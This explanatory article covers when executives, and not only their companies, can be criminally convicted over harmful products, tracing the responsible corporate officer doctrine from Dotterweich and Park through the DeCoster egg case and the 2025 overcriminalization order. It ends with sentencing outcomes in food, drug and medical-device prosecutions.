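# Personal criminal liability of executives for dangerous or defective technology

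## What does it mean to charge an executive, and not only the company, with a crime?

Personal criminal liability allows a court to convict an executive, and not only the company, when the company has done serious harm. An executive here is a director or senior manager with authority over the company's decisions. The question arises when a product, such as contaminated food or a car whose fuel tank explodes in a collision, kills or injures people. The injured can nearly always sue the company, and prosecutors can often charge it. Whether prosecutors can also charge an executive depends on local law and, above all, on what that person did and knew.

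The 2018 Camp fire in northern California shows that a company can be convicted of a crime even when prosecutors charge none of its executives. Worn-out power lines belonging to the local utility, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), started the fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, which is unintentional but criminal killing. The deal ruled out further criminal charges, the Los Angeles Times reported in *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over Camp fire* (2020). Bill Johnson, the chief executive, entered the pleas in court, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. He did so on the company's behalf, and had joined PG&E only after the fire. Prosecutors had discussed charging individuals but decided that they lacked the evidence, KPBS reported, so nobody faced prison. PG&E paid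 the maximum fine of $3.5 million, and $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation.

### Compensation and punishment

Civil law deals mainly in compensation. An injured person sues and receives money if they show that their claim is more likely true than not. The company usually pays, either as the defendant or by reimbursing its managers, which is called indemnification. Buell (2017) notes in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime* that American company law already requires directors and officers to take reasonable care to prevent crimes inside the firm, but that indemnification leaves them with little to lose personally if they don't.

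The state brings a criminal case to punish and publicly blame the defendant. As EBSCO's *Criminal law* explains, the prosecution must prove each element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil case. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, links this strictness to the penalties, since a conviction can take away a person's liberty. For the same reason, criminal law mostly punishes deliberate wrongdoing rather than accidents, with some exceptions.

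For a company, civil and criminal cases can have much the same result, since a company cannot go to prison and pays both damages and fines from its own funds. Unlike a civil judgment, though, a conviction allows a court to put the company on probation or bar it from some lines of business, and the loss of licences or government contracts may force it to close. The difference is much greater for an individual manager, who can be sent to prison and whose employer cannot serve the sentence instead.

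### What the prosecution has to prove

Lawyers divide a crime into elements, one of which is conduct, normally a voluntary act such as approving a design or ordering a shipment. A failure to act counts only where the law imposes a duty to act. As an example, the Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) cites a federal statute that punishes certain professionals, including doctors and teachers, who do not report child abuse.

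The restriction on failures to act matters a great deal for executives, because they are so often accused of doing nothing. Buell, a law professor at Duke University, imagines Albert, the head of a chemical company, who skips work to play golf and drink scotch. That day ageing equipment blows up the plant and kills the employees inside. In Buell's view, Albert broke no duty that criminal law now recognises, such as a parent's duty to get medical help for a sick child, though most people would call him responsible. Buell argues that if a manager's general duty of care were enough to make a failure to act criminal, the duties of innkeepers, tour guides and universities might be enough too.

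That conclusion is open to dispute. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 model statute that many US states have drawn on, accepts any duty "otherwise imposed by law". Buell concedes that its official commentary counts duties that arise from contract or from tort, the law of civil wrongs. Read literally, the commentary could make a manufacturer's ordinary duty of care a basis for criminal charges. Buell thinks the drafters overlooked the problem.

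Some offences also require a result. Selling a banned product can be a crime even if nobody gets hurt, but homicide requires a death, and the prosecution must prove that the accused's conduct caused it. Lumen Learning's *4.1 Criminal Elements*, an open textbook, treats causation and harm as additional elements of crimes that require a result. In the Camp fire prosecution, the district attorney, Michael Ramsey, left one death out of the charges because he could not prove that PG&E had caused it.

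Another element is the mental state, or mens rea, which covers what the accused intended, knew, foresaw or should have foreseen. It has to coincide with the conduct. If an executive learns of a defect only after the last unit has shipped, the executive did not knowingly sell a defective product, and a prosecutor would have to build the case on what the executive failed to do next, such as warning customers or recalling the product. That case would again raise the question of whether the executive had a duty to act.

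### The four mental states, and offences that need none

The Model Penal Code sorts mental states into four grades. The Code is not law anywhere, but by 1981 nearly two-thirds of the states had revised their criminal codes on its pattern, according to Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*. Federal statutes do not define mental states uniformly, and federal judges sometimes turn to the Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the grades with a drinking glass that falls from a rooftop restaurant. The product example is a portable electric heater. The last row covers strict liability offences, which require no guilty mental state for at least one element.

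| Mental state | What the prosecution must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The accused wanted the result. | An executive has a heater rewired and sent to a critic, hoping that it will burn him. |
| Knowledge | The accused was aware that the result was practically certain. | An executive sells a batch knowing that a wiring fault will shock anyone who switches a heater on. |
| Recklessness | The accused was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway. | An executive reads test reports of heaters catching fire and ships them to meet holiday orders. |
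| Criminal negligence | The accused failed to notice such a risk, and the failure fell far below what a reasonable person would have done. | An executive cancels the safety tests that any reasonable heater maker runs, and so never learns of the fires. |
| Strict liability | The accused did what the statute forbids, whatever he or she knew about the element in question. | A statute bans heaters without a cut-off switch, and an executive sells some, honestly believing that the supplier had fitted one. |

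Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so criminal negligence is enough only if the legislature has specified it. Ordinary carelessness is enough to lose a civil suit, but the Code's definition of negligence requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

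Only awareness of the risk separates recklessness from criminal negligence. This is awkward in a company, because the less an executive hears, the less serious the crime. Buell gives the example of Clara, the domineering head of a car company, who orders a small car that must cost no more than $15,000 and weigh no more than 1,500 pounds, then turns to trucks. Her engineers meet the limits with a cheap fuel tank, and 500 people die in explosions. The way Clara ran the firm almost guaranteed that she would not know enough to be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. A charge of recklessness or negligence looks more promising, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was unjustifiable. Every car maker sells products in which some people will die, and the law allows cheap cars. Buell doubts that a criminal court could say at what price or weight Clara's order became a crime.

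Strict liability, which allows conviction without proof of fault, avoids such difficulties and is exceptional for that reason. Foster explains that when a federal criminal statute contains no mental-state requirement, courts ordinarily presume that Congress meant to require one. The main exception is for public welfare offences, which are regulatory crimes meant to protect health or safety. The usual justification is that anyone who deals in explosives or toxic substances should expect strict regulation. The penalties are often modest, and under the Code a strict-liability conviction generally counts only as a "violation", the lowest grade of offence.

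### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the state of mind of people who act for it. US federal law does this through respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes a company liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. The company is liable even if it expressly forbade the act, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. The Model Penal Code and many states have narrower rules, which may require misconduct by senior managers before the company is guilty.

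The federal rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to refund one customer enough to lower its rate to 18 cents, so that it would not ship by water. A federal statute banned such rebates. The trial court fined the company $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, $6,000. On appeal, the company argued that fining it punished shareholders who had authorised no crime. The Court rejected that argument and ruled that a company that acts only through its agents, and profits from what they do, can be held responsible for their knowledge and intentions as well as their acts.

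Pomeroy was fined separately from the company. They were charged in the same indictment, but each had to be convicted. Respondeat superior attributes an employee's crime to the company, but no matching rule attributes the company's guilt to the people who run it. The employee whose crime made the company guilty may be a junior engineer or a branch clerk whom the chief executive never met. To convict the chief executive, prosecutors must prove every element of an offence against him or her personally.

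A company's conviction does not protect the individuals responsible. The Congressional Research Service notes that, with rare exceptions, statutes that expose a corporation to prosecution leave the individual wrongdoers liable too. In its 2008 guidelines, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors that charging a corporation is "not a substitute" for charging culpable individuals, and its current manual directs them to focus on individuals from the start of an investigation. These are official policies and do not show how often prosecutors charge individuals.

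Congress made railroads criminally liable because punishing individuals alone had failed to stop the rebates. The company kept the profit, while its employees were, in the Court's account, merely the instruments. The usual complaint now is the opposite, that companies pay and nobody at the top is held responsible.

### Five routes to an individual executive

Prosecutors who want to convict an executive over a dangerous product have five main routes, though not every country offers all of them.

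1. Personal commission of an offence such as manslaughter requires that the executive's own act, or failure to perform a legal duty, caused the death, and that the executive had the mental state the offence demands.
2. Helping another person's crime requires that the executive did something to further it and meant it to succeed.
3. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, a US rule for certain regulatory statutes, requires that the executive had authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so.
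4. An officer clause, a kind of provision common in British statutes, requires that the company committed an offence and that the offence came from the executive's consent, connivance or neglect.
5. Deception and reporting offences require that the executive deliberately misled investors, customers or officials, or failed to make a report that the law demanded, with whatever mental state the particular statute sets.

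An executive who knows that a subordinate is breaking the law and does nothing has not usually aided the crime, because knowledge or passive involvement is not enough, according to Just Security's guide. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, but someone who joins one is also liable for the foreseeable crimes that the others commit in carrying it out. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so there is no such thing as "oops I defrauded you", as Buell writes.

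Manslaughter, aiding a crime and fraud are easier to prove against the owner of a small firm who gives the orders in person than against a senior manager of a large one. Senior managers in large firms delegate the decisions that turn out to be fatal, and may never see the test result or memo showing the danger. Buell uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where the public holds the people at the top responsible but they cannot be convicted under ordinary criminal law. The responsible corporate officer doctrine narrows the gap because prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive took part in the offence or knew about it. Buell objects even to this, but considers it perhaps tolerable while the offence remains a misdemeanor, the less serious class of crime in American law.

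## Can an executive be convicted of a violation he or she knew nothing about?

A handful of regulatory statutes in the United States allow an executive to be convicted of a violation he or she knew nothing about. The main one is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which forbids shipping adulterated or misbranded food, drugs, medical devices or cosmetics between states. Misbranding covers false or inadequate labelling. Food counts as adulterated if it is filthy or decomposed, or if it was kept where filth might have got into it, so there can be a crime without any injury or proven contamination. The Act does not mention executives, but the Supreme Court applied it to them in two decisions, in 1943 and 1975, which created the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

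### Dotterweich and the meaning of "person"

Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company with three counts, two for misbranded drugs and one for an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but found Dotterweich guilty on all three. An appeals court reversed his conviction. The Act protects a dealer from punishment if the supplier has given a signed guarantee that the goods are lawful, and the judges doubted that Congress had expected anyone but the business to get one. They concluded that only the business could commit the offence, unless the business was a sham that hid the person behind it.

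The Supreme Court restored the convictions by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people. If the Act spared those people, he argued, its penalties would amount to what a congressional committee had called a "license fee" for illegal business. The Act already allowed conviction without proof that the accused knew he or she was doing wrong. Frankfurter accepted that this could be hard on individuals, but he thought Congress had chosen to put the risk on people who could at least find out the rules, because consumers could not protect themselves.

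Everyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful shipment was therefore guilty, but Frankfurter thought it "too treacherous" to define who had such a share and left that to prosecutors, trial judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, replied that it was Congress's job to define who was a criminal. He pointed out that early drafts of the Act expressly covered directors and officers who authorised, ordered or carried out a violation, but the final version left them out. He added that nobody had alleged that Dotterweich knew the adulterated drugs had been shipped.

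### Park and the rats in the warehouse

John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, wrote to him about the company's Philadelphia warehouse, where inspectors had found signs of rodents. In late 1971 inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found similar problems, including mouse droppings in the meat room. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. By March the Baltimore warehouse was cleaner, but inspectors still found contaminated food. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial.

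Park's defence was that he had delegated sanitation to what he called "dependable subordinates". When the 1972 letter came, the company's head lawyer told him that the vice president in Baltimore was already dealing with it, and Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination he admitted receiving the 1970 letter. He also admitted that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, that the system "wasn't working perfectly", and that he was responsible for any result in the company.

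The trial judge told the jurors to decide whether Park's job gave him authority and responsibility over the matters that had led to the charges. They could convict him even if he had not taken part or consciously done wrong, though his being chief executive did not by itself require a guilty verdict. They convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not asked the jury to find any "wrongful action", such as gross negligence.

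The Supreme Court reinstated the verdict by six votes to three. In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1975) found that the jury instructions, read as a whole, focused on Park's authority over the warehouse rather than his title. He also approved the use of the 1970 letter as evidence, because it showed that Park had reason to doubt his system of delegation before the rats were found in Baltimore.

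That letter makes *Park* a weaker precedent for punishing an executive who knew nothing than its reputation suggests. Park knew that the same arrangements had failed in Philadelphia, and the fifth count concerned conditions that persisted in the Baltimore building after the FDA wrote to him about it.

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the dissenters, agreed with the standard that Burger described, which he called "the language of negligence". He objected that the jurors had never been told about it. The trial judge had told them that Park was guilty if he was responsible, but not what "responsible" meant. Stewart thought this was the same as telling them to convict Park if they thought him guilty. The judge had declined a request to explain the phrase because he believed that *Dotterweich* left its meaning to the jury. Murphy had warned of something like this in 1943.

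### What prosecutors must prove, and the claim of powerlessness

Under *Park*, the government must prove that a violation occurred, that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he or she failed to do so. It need not prove knowledge, intent or personal involvement. The failure also serves as the causal link between the executive and the violation.

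The doctrine supplies the duty to act that was missing in Buell's example of Albert, the golfing head of the chemical company. Burger held that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires executives to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to set up measures to prevent them. He called these demands "perhaps onerous" but no more than the public may expect of people who choose to run such businesses.

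However, the Act does not require the impossible. An executive may claim to have been powerless to prevent or correct the violation, but must produce some evidence of this. The government then has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the executive did have the power.

Minoru Hata, the president of a food company in Hawaii, tried this defence a year later, in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976). Birds were flying into the company's warehouse on Maui and eating from the bags of rice. Hata had known about them since August 1971 and had tried several devices to keep them out. When FDA inspectors came in May and June 1972, he was planning to enclose the food in a huge wire cage. He argued that he had been powerless to build it because the materials had not arrived from the mainland. The judges answered that a wire cage was not a new idea and that he could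 have thought of it in 1971. They held that the jury did not need to hear about the defence.

Government lawyers wanted a stricter rule, under which the defence would succeed only if the executive could not have prevented the violation even by shutting the warehouse. The court did not decide the point. Under that rule, a chief executive could rarely use the defence, because he or she can almost always stop shipments, but a plant manager without that authority might still use it.

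On the same day, the same court rejected a version of the defence based on a disobedient employee. Dean Starr, secretary-treasurer of another food company, was responsible for a warehouse that mice had invaded after a farmer ploughed the next field. After a first inspection, the company ordered the janitor to clean up. The janitor did not, possibly to sabotage the company, and Starr never checked. A month later the inspector found the mice still there. Judge Eugene Wright (1976), in *United States v. Starr*, held that an executive must "anticipate and counteract" the failings of the people to whom he delegates. Wright also thought that anyone with a minimum of foresight would expect mice to flee a ploughed field. Starr was fined $200 on each of three counts.

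Both men knew about the animals before the inspections that led to their convictions. Their cases show how hard it is for an executive to prove powerlessness after a warning, but it is more debatable how the cases apply to an executive who was never warned.

### Misdemeanor and felony

A first violation is a misdemeanor, with up to a year in prison. The Act still sets the maximum fine at $1,000, but a general sentencing statute has raised that to $100,000 for an individual, or $250,000 if someone died, according to Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by a lawyer who represents food-poisoning victims. The same conduct becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison and a $250,000 fine, if the defendant has an earlier conviction under the Act or acted with intent to defraud or mislead. Misleading the FDA counts as well as misleading customers, according to Subject to Inquiry's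 *Executive Order on Overcriminalization Food Drug and Cosmetic Act* (2025). The number of people hurt does not affect the grade of the offence.

Under the rule on earlier convictions, an executive who has one misdemeanor conviction and then presides over another violation meets the statutory definition of a felony, even without knowing about the new violation. Stewart warned in his *Park* dissent that a conviction with a $250 fine could later support a substantial prison sentence for someone else.

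### Prison without knowledge: the Quality Egg case

Courts had seldom imprisoned anyone under the doctrine, and neither Park nor Dotterweich went to prison, but Jack DeCoster and his son Peter did. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. Judge Diana Murphy recounted in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) that some salmonella tests of the hens and barns came back positive in 2006, and more did as the years went on. The company tested its eggs only once before a federal egg-safety rule took effect in July 2010, and the result was negative. Officials estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs. That August, FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about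 39 times the national rate.

Quality Egg pleaded guilty to two felonies, bribing a Department of Agriculture inspector and selling eggs with false labels, and to the misdemeanor of shipping adulterated food. The DeCosters, father and son, pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanor. Prosecutors agreed that their investigation had found nobody at the company, including the DeCosters, who knew the eggs were contaminated when they were sold. The DeCosters agreed that they had the authority to detect and prevent the sales. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. He called the company's sanitation "egregious" and found that the two men had ignored the positive tests in the barns and had known that employees deceived and bribed inspectors.

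On appeal the DeCosters did not contest their convictions, but argued that a prison sentence of any length violated the constitutional guarantee of due process because it punished them for what their employees had done. In 1999 a federal appeals court in another region had held that a state may not imprison people unless they are personally to blame in some way beyond having a "responsible relation" to the offence.

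The three judges gave three different answers. Murphy upheld the sentences. She reasoned that the doctrine punishes executives for their own failure to prevent a violation, not for someone else's act, and that the DeCosters had been negligent. She also held that due process allows a public welfare offence without a guilty mind if the penalty is fairly small, a conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation, and Congress intended the result. She found both the three-month sentences and the one-year maximum small enough.

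Judge Raymond Gruender voted with Murphy on a narrower ground. He read *Park* as requiring negligence, and said that imprisoning an executive purely for a subordinate's crime would raise serious due-process concerns. He considered negligence established because the trial judge had found that the DeCosters knew or should have known of the risks in the barns. Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He saw no guilty mind, and perhaps not even negligence. The DeCosters' company had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs, and by the government's own account the two men had not known the eggs were contaminated. Murphy had relied on a 1943 appeal that upheld three months in prison for a company president who shipped bad eggs, but Beam thought later Supreme Court decisions had made that case obsolete.

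Because Gruender's vote decided the appeal, the case is best read as allowing prison for an executive who was negligent but did not know of the violation. It is poor authority for imprisoning an executive who took reasonable care, since two of the three judges had grave constitutional doubts about doing so. The negligence was also ordinary negligence, not the "gross deviation" that the Model Penal Code requires.

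No jury found it beyond a reasonable doubt, either. The trial judge found the facts on the lower civil standard, with the DeCosters' agreement. Gruender noted that they had given up their objection to this by not raising it on appeal, but another defendant could raise it.

The order in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) records that three other Eighth Circuit judges wanted the full court to rehear the case, but they were too few to order a rehearing. In May 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

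### The presumption that crimes need a guilty mind

Beam's dissent drew on a line of Supreme Court cases that has grown since *Dotterweich*. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Court reversed the conviction of a man who had taken spent bomb casings from a government range, believing that the air force had abandoned them. The statute did not mention intent, but the Court read in a requirement to prove it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that had been altered to fire automatically. Possessing such a weapon without registering it was a crime, and the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire automatically. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), about doctors accused of prescribing opioids unlawfully, the Court required proof that they knew or intended that their prescriptions were unauthorised.

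These cases have not overruled *Dotterweich* or *Park*. The presumption is only a guide to what Congress meant, and the Court has twice decided what Congress meant by the food and drug misdemeanor. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but, as Burger noted, House and Senate negotiators removed the amendment. *Morissette* made an exception for public welfare offences, and Burger quoted it to support Park's conviction.

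The presumption is stronger when the punishment is heavier. Murphy, discussing what counts as a small penalty, cited a 1985 appeal about a different statute. The judges in that appeal held that a felony conviction with a two-year maximum sentence was too serious to impose without a guilty mind. The felony for repeat offenders under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has a three-year maximum. A prosecutor who used it against an executive who knew nothing of the second violation would face a strong constitutional challenge.

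### Other statutes, and products in general

Congress has since written the doctrine into some environmental laws. The criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act, which governs pollution of rivers and lakes, define "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer", and the Clean Air Act has similar wording. These definitions settle the question that divided the Court in *Dotterweich*, whether executives are covered at all. The main water-pollution crimes still require negligence or knowledge, so prosecutors have to prove a mental state as well as a responsible position.

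The doctrine does not apply to most other products, because it makes an executive answerable for a violation of a statute, and no general federal statute makes it a crime to sell a dangerous product regardless of fault. The Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers most household goods, reserves prison for knowing and wilful violations. Manslaughter requires its own mental state, and a prosecutor cannot replace it with proof that the accused was in charge. If the product in Buell's example had been contaminated cheese instead of a cheap car, Clara could have been convicted because she had the authority to stop the violation.

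Legal scholars disagree about whether courts could extend the doctrine without Congress. Amy Sepinwall's *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014) defends the doctrine and favors using it more widely. But she agrees with two of its critics, Richard Singer and Douglas Husak, that extending it from food and drugs to another field without further justification would be illegitimate, and she tries to supply that justification. The current Supreme Court is unlikely to extend the doctrine without Congress, given *Staples* and *Ruan*.

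### The 2025 executive order and enforcement since

On 9 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on "overcriminalization" in federal regulations. The order describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored" and asks agencies to consider civil enforcement instead (Federal Register, 2025). Prosecutors are to focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. Each agency had a year to publish a list of the regulatory crimes it enforces, and the order strongly discourages prosecution for anything not on the list. Trump had issued a similar order at the end of his first term, but President Joe Biden revoked it in 2021, according to Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025).

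An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule *Park*, and this one expressly gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. It may not cover the food and drug misdemeanor. It defines a criminal regulatory offence as a federal regulation that carries a criminal penalty, and Marler Blog points out that the misdemeanor is in the Act itself. That is a good argument on the wording, but the Justice Department decides whom to charge, and it can follow the spirit of the order even where the definitions don't apply.

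Industry lawyers expected it to matter. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) predicted that it could greatly reduce the number of criminal cases under the Act. Partners at another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025), thought prosecutors might instead bring felony charges where they would once have settled for a misdemeanor. Either change would reduce the number of no-fault pleas, on which the doctrine mostly depends.

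In September 2025 the Justice Department dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had supervised these prosecutions, and moved the criminal work to a new unit with 23 of the branch's prosecutors, according to Marler Blog. In May 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, published its list, which contained fourteen FDA offences, seven of them strict liability. The department also committed to evaluating alternatives to prosecuting strict liability offences.

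Later that month Abuelito Cheese, whose queso fresco had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor, so prosecutors still use the charge after the order, at least against companies. The FDA had warned Abuelito about listeria eight months before the outbreak, so even a sceptical prosecutor might have pursued the company. Ropes & Gray reports convictions of individuals in the months after the order, including a sleep-clinic owner and a drug company's sales chief, both for offences involving intent to defraud or mislead.

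It is uncertain whether an executive without such intent still risks prison. Marler Blog found no one who had gone to prison on the responsible-officer theory alone since the DeCosters, though at least one sentence was never announced. Johannes Vulto and Mary Ann Bliesner, who owned small food companies, pleaded guilty to misdemeanors in more recent cases, and both received probation.

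## What happened to executives in the food, drug and medical-device cases?

Executives convicted over contaminated food, mislabelled drugs and faulty medical devices have received anything from a fine to 28 years in prison. Most of the difference comes from the charge. The misdemeanor used against Park carries at most a year in prison for each count, while a fraud conviction can bring decades. The table lists seven prosecutions, from the heaviest sentence to the lightest.

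| Company and product | People hurt | What the executives knew | Result in court | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation of America, peanut products with salmonella | More than 700 reported ill; estimates of 22,000 ill and nine dead | Stewart Parnell helped to invent test certificates | Jury convicted him of 67 felonies, including fraud | 28 years in prison |
| New England Compounding Center, steroid injections with mould | 753 infected, at least 64 of whom died | Barry Cadden shipped drugs before sterility results came back | Jury convicted him of racketeering and fraud but rejected the murder allegations; he later pleaded no contest to 11 manslaughters in Michigan | 14½ years (federal) and 10 to 15 years (Michigan), served together |
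| Synthes and Norian, bone cement | Three patients died; nobody proved that the cement killed them | The judge found that the executives knew of the illegal trials and took part | Four executives pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor each | Five to nine months in prison |
| Magellan Diagnostics, blood tests for lead | Thousands got falsely low results | Three executives knew of the fault and misled customers or officials | All three pleaded guilty to felonies | Six to twelve months of home detention |
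| Purdue Frederick, the painkiller OxyContin | Not established in the case | Prosecutors did not charge knowledge | Three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor | Probation, and payments of $34.5 million |
| Acclarent, a sinus device | No charge depended on an injury | Jury rejected the claim that they intended to defraud | Jury convicted two executives of 10 misdemeanors and acquitted them of 14 felonies | Fines of $1 million and $500,000 |
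| Blue Bell, ice cream with listeria | Ten ill, three of whom died | Prosecutors alleged that Paul Kruse hid positive tests | Jury could not agree on fraud; he then pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor | $100,000 fine |

### Long sentences for fraud

Stewart Parnell owned and ran Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanut products to other food companies. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella from its plant in Blakely, Georgia, made people ill in 46 states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated from the reported cases that more than 22,000 people had fallen ill and nine had died, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. The company's customers relied on certificates that summarised laboratory results. Parnell, his brother Michael (a food broker) and two plant managers faked some of these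 certificates, stating that food was free of dangerous bacteria when nobody had tested it or when tests had found bacteria. Parnell also gave false or misleading answers to FDA inspectors investigating the outbreak.

Prosecutors charged Stewart Parnell with defrauding the companies that had bought his peanuts. They never charged him with killing or sickening anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015). In 2014 a jury convicted him on all but one of 68 felony counts, which included conspiracy, wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and obstruction of justice. The maximum sentence was 803 years, according to the ABA Journal's *Peanut executive avoids maximum 803-year sentence in food-safety case*, and Judge W. Louis Sands gave him 28. Michael Parnell got 20 years, and Mary Wilkerson, who had risen from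 receptionist to quality assurance manager, got five for obstruction.

Sands did take the illnesses into account when he sentenced Parnell. He held Parnell accountable for more than $100 million in losses and harm to more than 250 victims, and found that Parnell should have known he was creating a reckless risk of death or serious injury. He also found that the brothers' conduct had caused the illnesses. Federal judges can generally make such findings on the civil standard of proof, so the outbreak could lengthen Parnell's sentence even though no jury had found beyond a reasonable doubt that he caused it.

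Federal prosecutors have no general homicide statute for deaths caused by a product, since the states punish most killings. In the New England Compounding Center case, they tried to get round this with the racketeering statute, a law against organised crime that punishes people who run an enterprise through a pattern of other crimes, which can include murder under state law. The company was a Massachusetts pharmacy that mixed drugs in bulk. In 2012, mould in its steroid injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis and other infections. Prosecutors accused Barry Cadden, the company's president, part-owner and head pharmacist, of 25 second-degree murders as part of the pattern.

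In March 2017 a Boston jury convicted Cadden of racketeering, based on mail fraud, and of selling misbranded drugs with intent to defraud, but did not find the murders proved. He had presented the pharmacy's drugs to hospitals and clinics as sterile and properly made, while it used expired ingredients and shipped batches before the sterility results came back. The judge sentenced him to nine years. An appeals court ordered resentencing, and in 2021 his term rose to fourteen and a half years. Glenn Chin, the pharmacist who supervised the rooms where staff made the injections, was tried separately with a similar verdict and eventually received ten and a half years.

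Michigan then prosecuted both men for the deaths of 11 patients there. In 2024 each pleaded no contest to 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. The state convictions put the deaths on Cadden's criminal record, but his Michigan sentence of 10 to 15 years is about as long as the federal sentence he had already received for fraud, and the two run at the same time.

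Executives have received long sentences even in cases without dozens of deaths. AbTox made sterilisers for hospital instruments, and a jury convicted two of its directors of fraud in *United States v. Caputo*. In 2006, Judge Ruben Castillo sentenced the president, Ross Caputo, to ten years and his colleague Robert Riley to six.

### Probation and short prison terms for the misdemeanor

Prosecutors rarely used the responsible corporate officer doctrine in the three decades after *Park*, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*. The case that revived it concerned OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Between 1995 and 2001, supervisors and employees at its maker, Purdue Frederick, marketed the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. They told some doctors that the active ingredient was hard to extract for injection,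 although the company's own study had found that about 68% of it could be extracted from a crushed tablet. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding with intent to defraud or mislead and agreed to pay about $600 million.

Three executives pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor: Michael Friedman, the former chief executive; Howard Udell, the chief lawyer; and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief scientist. They admitted only that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false marketing. In *United States v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, Judge James Jones had to decide whether to accept an agreement that kept them out of prison. He noted that they had chosen to run the business and had been "generously rewarded" for it. He called the question "a close one", but decided against prison because the government had not proved that they knew of the wrongdoing. Each got three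 years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. Together they also gave up $34.5 million in pay, including $19 million from Friedman.

*The Crime of Doing Nothing*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that defended the company, objected that prosecutors had abandoned a sensible policy. It argued that they had previously brought the misdemeanor charge only against executives who were personally responsible for a violation or had at least been on notice of it. Park fits that description because the FDA had warned him by letter.

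The convictions also led the Department of Health and Human Services to bar the three men from federal health programmes, which may have mattered more to them than probation. These programmes will not pay for anything an excluded person supplies. This makes it hard to work for a drug company, because so much of the industry's income comes from the programmes. The department first set the exclusion at 20 years. It cut this to 15 because the men had helped the authorities combat OxyContin abuse, and then to 12 because its appeals board found no evidence that the misbranding had harmed patients.

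The executives argued in court that an offence requiring no guilty mind could not be a misdemeanor "relating to fraud", as the exclusion law required. Judge Douglas Ginsburg rejected this in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012). He held that the wording covered any conviction with a factual connection to fraud, and these men had admitted failing to stop one. He also saw no serious constitutional problem, since the government may refuse to deal with managers who could have prevented a fraud against it. But the normal exclusion for a misdemeanor was three years, and the department had not explained why these men should get twelve. The precedents it had cited involved people sentenced to prison for felonies or for defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The court sent the case back for the department to justify or change the length.

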